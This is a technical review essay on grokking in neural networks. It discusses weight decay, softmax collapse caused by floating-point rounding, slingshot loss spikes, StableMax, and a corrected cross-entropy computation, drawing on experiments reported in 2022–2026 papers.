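In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a general version for very weak weight decay. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half its entries. The true table was a combination of three simple patterns. The model fitted the known entries early with a more complicated table, and the extra patterns faded only as the norm fell.

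The theorem describes how the weights move and does not guarantee that a smaller norm generalizes better. It also does not apply to cross-entropy once a network classifies every training example correctly. Without weight decay, the weights then keep growing, so they never reach a set of finite, perfect solutions to drift along. Musat leaves that case open, as do Boursier and colleagues. Their work therefore doesn't conflict with the 2025 paper, whose main claims concern this case.

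### Fourier features without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues had attributed the removal of memorized answers to weight decay. Prieto and colleagues examined a StableMax network that had grokked modular addition without weight decay. When they broke down its output weights into frequencies, a few frequencies dominated, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Prieto and colleagues call these results "very superficial."

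The finding doesn't challenge the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, and if anything suggests that quite different networks reach similar solutions. But it casts doubt on whether weight decay is needed to remove the memorized answers afterward. The evidence is limited, because a few strong frequencies in the weights do not show that the network has discarded those answers. Since the norm was rising, the general solution could have grown large enough to outweigh them. Prieto and colleagues did not measure the excluded loss, the training loss with the key frequencies removed, which would help settle this.

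They also suggest why a penalty on the absolute size of the weights had failed to produce grokking in transformers. Scaling up increases large weights by more than small ones, but this penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so it may be too weak to hold back the largest weights. They did not test this explanation.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights. They called this explanation incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. The StableMax and ⊥Grad runs add more cases it doesn't cover, since those models also generalise without weight decay.

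However, Prieto and colleagues did not test the theory's main predictions, which concern ungrokking and the critical dataset size. Ungrokking is the loss of generalization when training continues on a smaller dataset. Rounding errors explain it poorly, because they would tend to freeze a network in its current state rather than return it to memorizing. Failure on small training sets could result both from early collapse, as Prieto and colleagues propose, and from memorization becoming the more efficient solution, as Varma and colleagues propose.

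There may be a way to join the two accounts. For homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2020 that gradient descent tends to increase the normalized margin, even after training accuracy has reached 100%:

normalized margin = smallest margin on any training example / ‖θ‖^L

Gradient descent's preference for larger normalized margins closely resembles circuit efficiency. Suppose two solutions in a three-layer network both reach a margin of 10, one at a norm of 5 and the other at a norm of 6. Dividing by the cube of the norm gives normalized margins of 10/125 = 0.080 and 10/216 = 0.046, so gradient descent would favour the first even without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues point out that softmax collapse stops this process. The preference could be the built-in bias that Varma and colleagues suspected, and rounding errors could be why it so often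 fails to appear.

That link is an inference that no experiment has established here. The process can be extremely slow, and a network is not guaranteed to find the best solution overall. The theory also assumes a loss that falls exponentially as the logits grow, as cross-entropy does. The StableMax loss falls much more slowly, so the theory may not cover the runs that most need explaining. One test would be to train networks without weight decay on training sets below the critical size while preventing collapse. If efficiency still matters, the networks should continue to memorize.

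### Lazy training and the loss function

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with α, a factor that multiplies a network's output. Prieto and colleagues confirmed that α shifts the time of generalization in shallow networks with MSE loss, which generalize without regularization. With cross-entropy and no regularization, changing α affected how soon the network fitted its training data, but no value they tried produced grokking. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains much of the delay, but add that networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to leave the lazy phase because large outputs cause collapse.

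MSE loss limits this growth because outputs can overshoot their targets. If a network gives 0.8 for the right answer and 0 for the others, multiplying the outputs by 1.25 brings the error to zero, but multiplying them by 2 gives 1.6, which is further from the target of 1 than 0.8 was. This limit explains why shallow networks with MSE loss could grok without weight decay.

Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize under MSE loss without regularization, whatever the value of α. MSE loss has no softmax to collapse and does not keep falling as outputs grow, so the failure must have another cause. Prieto and colleagues report the failure but do not explain it.

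In a later study, *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) question whether α measures laziness in transformers. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW. Kumar and colleagues had divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable, which makes sense for MSE and SGD. AdamW already rescales its steps, so the same division makes them much smaller when α is large and also weakens weight decay. A larger α slowed grokking with this adjustment but sped it up at a fixed learning rate. The networks' internal features changed throughout training, which does not fit a long lazy phase followed by a switch.

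The speed-up seems to contradict the temperature experiment, where larger logits meant a longer delay. But Truong held the norm fixed, while Singh and colleagues let it change under weight decay. A network with a larger α can produce the same logits from smaller weights, so the two experiments may not compare the same thing, though neither study tested this.

### Why the remaining gradient should generalize

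The 2025 paper explains what hinders generalization much better than what causes it. Prieto and colleagues hypothesize that "gradient descent leads to grokking by default" unless collapse stops it. Their proof about ⊥Grad shows only that a small enough step lowers the training loss. Many changes to the weights could do that, including some that only make a network more confident in its memorized answers.

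Removing the obstacle does not always work either. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their transformer, keeping the norm constant no longer produced generalization. The attention part of the network, which decides how much weight to give each input, had become too sharply focused to train well. The network generalized again only after they applied weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers. Lyu and colleagues had also built a task on which further training destroyed a good solution. Whether the remaining gradient leads to a general rule therefore depends on the task and the architecture. The proposed explanations for why it does, such as efficient circuits and wide margins, come from the earlier accounts.

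## Later tests of the rounding-error claim, 2025 and 2026

### Slingshots

Some float32 networks had grokked without weight decay in very long runs, which is puzzling if rounding errors end learning. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that the training loss of such networks repeatedly stayed near zero for long stretches and then suddenly spiked.

Thilak and colleagues' main example was a two-layer transformer learning modular division with Adam and no weight decay, close to the setting in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. The transformer fitted its training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps. Meanwhile, its last layer went through a repeating cycle that Thilak and colleagues called a slingshot. The layer's weight norm grew quickly while the features, its inputs from the layers below, barely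 changed. Then the network misclassified some training examples, the loss spiked, the features changed rapidly and the norm levelled off. Test accuracy typically jumped at this point.

Without weight decay, Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost only in runs with slingshots. When they raised Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger ε also slows learning directly, so the loss of slingshots may not explain the failure to generalize. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, Adam takes 91% of a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸ and 1% when ε is 10⁻⁵. Thilak and colleagues also reached similar test accuracy without clear slingshots by adding weight decay or by normalizing the last layer's weights and inputs.

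They suspected that the spikes came from sharp curvature in the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that slingshots can disappear in float64 and pointed to numerical precision instead. Prieto and colleagues guessed that slingshots help networks escape full collapse. Zero gradients would shrink Adam's running averages, so the next step could be large enough to move the network out of collapse. They left open whether collapse causes slingshots.

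### How collapse causes a spike

Liu and colleagues (not the *Omnigrok* group) answered this question in *Grokking or Glitching?* (ICML 2026). Their argument starts from the fact that softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for the logits add up to zero. As a result, the average of the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, never changes under gradient descent.

Collapse breaks this balance because it removes only the correct class's gradient. The remaining gradients add up to r, the total probability of the wrong answers. Each step then pushes the average weight vector W away from the average feature vector μ, and the same error pushes μ away from W:

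W_new = W − (ηr/K) · μ

μ_new = μ − ηr · W

Here η is the learning rate and K is the number of classes. The two vectors end up pointing in opposite directions, and both grow by a factor of about 1 + ηr/√K per step. Their product adds the same increasingly negative number to every logit, so the predictions don't change.

The formula may also explain why slingshots appear with Adam and not with SGD. In the earlier example with a correct logit of 22, r is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. With 97 classes and a learning rate of 0.001, the two vectors would take about 220 billion steps to double under SGD. With Adam, the effective learning rate can approach 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000, when recent gradients are tiny, and doubling then takes about 2,200 steps.

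The growth causes a spike only indirectly. Training examples near a decision boundary have a larger r, so their features move faster than those of other examples in the same class. Eventually some of these examples' margins fall back below the rounding cutoff, and their correct-class gradients suddenly return at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Recent gradients have averaged only 3 × 10⁻⁹, so Adam is still dividing by a very small number and takes an oversized step.

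Liu and colleagues calculated that this step should change each weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. During a spike, they measured two sharp peaks at that size, compared with typical changes of about 10⁻⁵ just before it. The agreement is only rough support, because the same formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, far more than they measured before the spike. The growth formula is also idealized, since it assumes plain gradient descent, equally common classes, nearly identical features within each class and an r that hardly changes.

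Their interventions are stronger evidence. Computing the loss in float64 removed the spikes, even with the weights still in float32. Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes the gradients add up to zero again, also removed them. They also tried switching from Adam to plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 100,000, as soon as the loss reached zero. A spike still appeared at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered from it. These tests show that the rounding error causes the spikes and that very large steps are enough to trigger them.

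The effect also occurs in image classification, where Liu and colleagues saw spikes in all 20 runs across four architectures. They saw none in ResNet18, where r fell too quickly for the growth to build up. In one narrow network, float64 removed the late spikes but left the early oscillations in the loss, which do come from curvature.

But rounding may not be the only trigger. The LessWrong forum post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes similar spikes with hinge loss, which becomes exactly zero without rounding once every training example has a large enough margin. An adaptive optimizer can then take too large a step when the gradient returns, regardless of why it vanished.

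### Spikes that accompany grokking

On division modulo 97, Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps, although their table of settings lists only 100,000. Collapse stopped test accuracy from rising in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, but here it set off spikes that accompanied grokking, so it seems to have two opposite effects. Truong had also found a case, in a float64 check, in which a partly collapsed network grokked sooner.

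Both can happen partly because Adam can enlarge the wrong classes' remaining gradients until they move the weights a long way. Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as disturbances that move the network to a different region, where it may find a more general solution. The timing fits this idea but does not show that the spikes caused the improvement. A better test would compare against a network with neither rounding errors nor spikes.

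### Correcting the arithmetic

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made that comparison possible by rewriting the cross-entropy calculation. At a logit margin m, the gradient for the correct logit is

1 / (1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic. Standard software uses the left side, which rounds to zero in collapse. The corrected version uses the right side, where the denominator still rounds to 1 but the numerator keeps the small number. For the loss, it uses log1p, a standard function that computes log(1 + x) accurately when x is tiny. At a correct logit of 22, the corrected version gives a loss of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, where the usual calculation gives zero. In float32 it works up to a margin of about 88, compared with 16.6 for the usual version.

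Unlike StableMax, this correction leaves the mathematical loss unchanged, and unlike float64, it does more than move the cutoff.

Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 31, using AdamW with strong weight decay (λ = 1). The table shows averages over three to five runs. "Zero-sum correction", Liu and colleagues' method, subtracts the average logit gradient.

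| Loss | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margin, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 17.9 |
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 13.0 |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 17.9 |
| Zero-sum correction, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 17.0 |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 3,200 |

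The corrected loss removed the spikes and sped up grokking in all five runs at ε = 10⁻⁸. But rounding errors lowered final accuracy with the standard loss by only a few points, so with weight decay they hinder generalization without preventing it. The gap between StableMax and the corrected loss is uncertain, because StableMax results had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across runs at the default ε.

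StableMax produced margins in the thousands, but these margins do not cause collapse because StableMax is equivalent to an ordinary softmax applied to log(x + 1) for positive logits. A logit of 3,200 is therefore treated like a logit of about 8 in an ordinary softmax.

The experiment also revises the idea, based on SGD, that even weak weight decay protects a network from collapse. AdamW rescales the gradient before applying it, so for each weight θ with gradient g, the two forces balance when

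|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

Barron and colleagues predict that the margin m settles near ln(1/ε), because the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). The margins measured with the corrected loss were close to this prediction at all three values of ε. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the predicted margin is 18.4, just above the float32 cutoff of 16.6. At ε = 10⁻⁷, it is 16.1, below the cutoff, and the standard loss settles without spikes. Whether a network with weight decay collapses can therefore depend on ε, which most users leave at its default.

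### When spikes help and when they hurt

Rounding errors did much more damage without weight decay. Barron and colleagues trained a network with fully connected layers to compute a² + b² modulo 97, with ε = 10⁻¹⁶. The standard and corrected losses gave the same results up to about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. The standard version then reached the cutoff and a spike cut its accuracy to 23%, while the corrected version rose to 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

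These runs show that rounding errors can destroy a solution that is still improving, not just stop its progress. The drop may be unusually large, though, because an ε of 10⁻¹⁶ is 100 million times smaller than the default and lets Adam take much larger steps after its gradients have nearly vanished.

Barron and colleagues argue that spikes seem helpful only when nothing else controls the size of the weights. If a network has layer normalization before its output layer, larger weights below it leave the logits unchanged but make each training step smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges those weights, so it acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. This may explain some earlier observations, but it does not easily explain the stepwise rise on division, because Liu and colleagues turned layer normalization off in their main runs on that task.

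The zero-sum correction removes the spikes, but after collapse it gives the correct logit only 1/K of the gradient it should receive, which is 1/31 in this task. With ε at 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁶, the network trained with the correction stayed near 49% test accuracy, while the uncorrected loss, with its spikes, reached about 96%. This fits the guess by Prieto and colleagues that slingshots can help a network escape collapse. Spikes may be better than remaining collapsed, and accurate arithmetic may be better than either. The comparison doesn't settle the point, because the correction changes the gradients as well as removing the spikes.

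### Does gradient descent grok by default?

Prieto and colleagues proposed that gradient descent groks unless collapse stops it. The run on a² + b² supports part of this claim. A network without weight decay, with only the rounding corrected, kept improving past the point where the standard loss failed.

This is only a partial test. Test accuracy rose from 61% at the cutoff to 85%, so the correction did not turn complete failure into success. The harder case in the 2025 paper was addition modulo 113 with 40% of the pairs and no weight decay, where networks never did better than guessing. The runs that Barron and colleagues reported on that task used weight decay. No one has yet shown in these tests that accurate rounding alone would let networks generalize in the harder case.

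The time grokking takes also depends on the optimizer. Liu and colleagues credit Lyu and colleagues with an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent, but that is a loose reading. In Lyu and colleagues' run, test accuracy began to rise when the sum of the learning rates reached roughly 10¹⁰⁰. The run took far fewer steps than that because the learning rate kept growing. At the constant learning rate of 0.002 that Lyu and colleagues used with weight decay, test accuracy would not begin to rise until about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps.

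In principle, this result supports the claim, since the network generalized without weight decay or an adaptive optimizer. But it also shows why accurate rounding isn't enough in practice. In theory, the loss under gradient descent falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time, so the margin grows roughly as ln t. The margin would then be about 230 at the start of the rise and 23,000 at its end, when t is around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both are far above 88, where even the corrected loss runs out of range in float32.

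Adam makes the process much faster because its steps shrink far less as the loss falls. Prieto and colleagues had to rescale the learning rate to see the effect with SGD. The claim is therefore more plausible for optimizers that keep their steps large than for plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, where grokking by default may take more training steps than anyone could run.

### Language models and practical use

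Outside small tasks, collapse usually affects only some of the training examples. Liu and colleagues trained the image network VGG11 in batches of 256, and about half of its examples were in collapse after a million steps. There were no spikes, because the other examples kept supplying gradients, which kept Adam's effective learning rate from becoming too large. The logits still grew rapidly late in training. Removing the average feature vector or the average weight vector slowed the growth of the weights considerably.

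They also trained a language model with 110 million parameters on web text, without weight decay. About 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step, or 3%, had a computed loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of stock phrases, such as "org" in "example.org". Higher precision led to larger logits, the opposite of its effect in the image networks. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 when it was computed in float64.

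Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from uneven token frequencies. Common tokens can pull the average weight vector and the average feature vector in the same direction, so both grow even without rounding errors. Collapse pushes them in opposite directions and may partly limit this growth. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but removing the average weight vector did stabilize the logits. The result suggests that more precise arithmetic does not always keep logits smaller. The comparison did not measure generalization.

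StableMax has also been used outside grokking research. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025), a small network for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, used it for training on few examples, as did its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (2025). These uses could support the numerical-stability account of grokking only if a comparison isolated StableMax's contribution.

For most users, the corrected loss is the simpler option, since it leaves the softmax mathematically unchanged and adds no meaningful slowdown. An early version of the published code gave invalid gradients when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity, which can happen when a model masks out options. The bug did not affect the experiments, and Barron and colleagues have since fixed it. They acknowledge that margins as extreme as those in their tests are uncommon in standard large-scale training.
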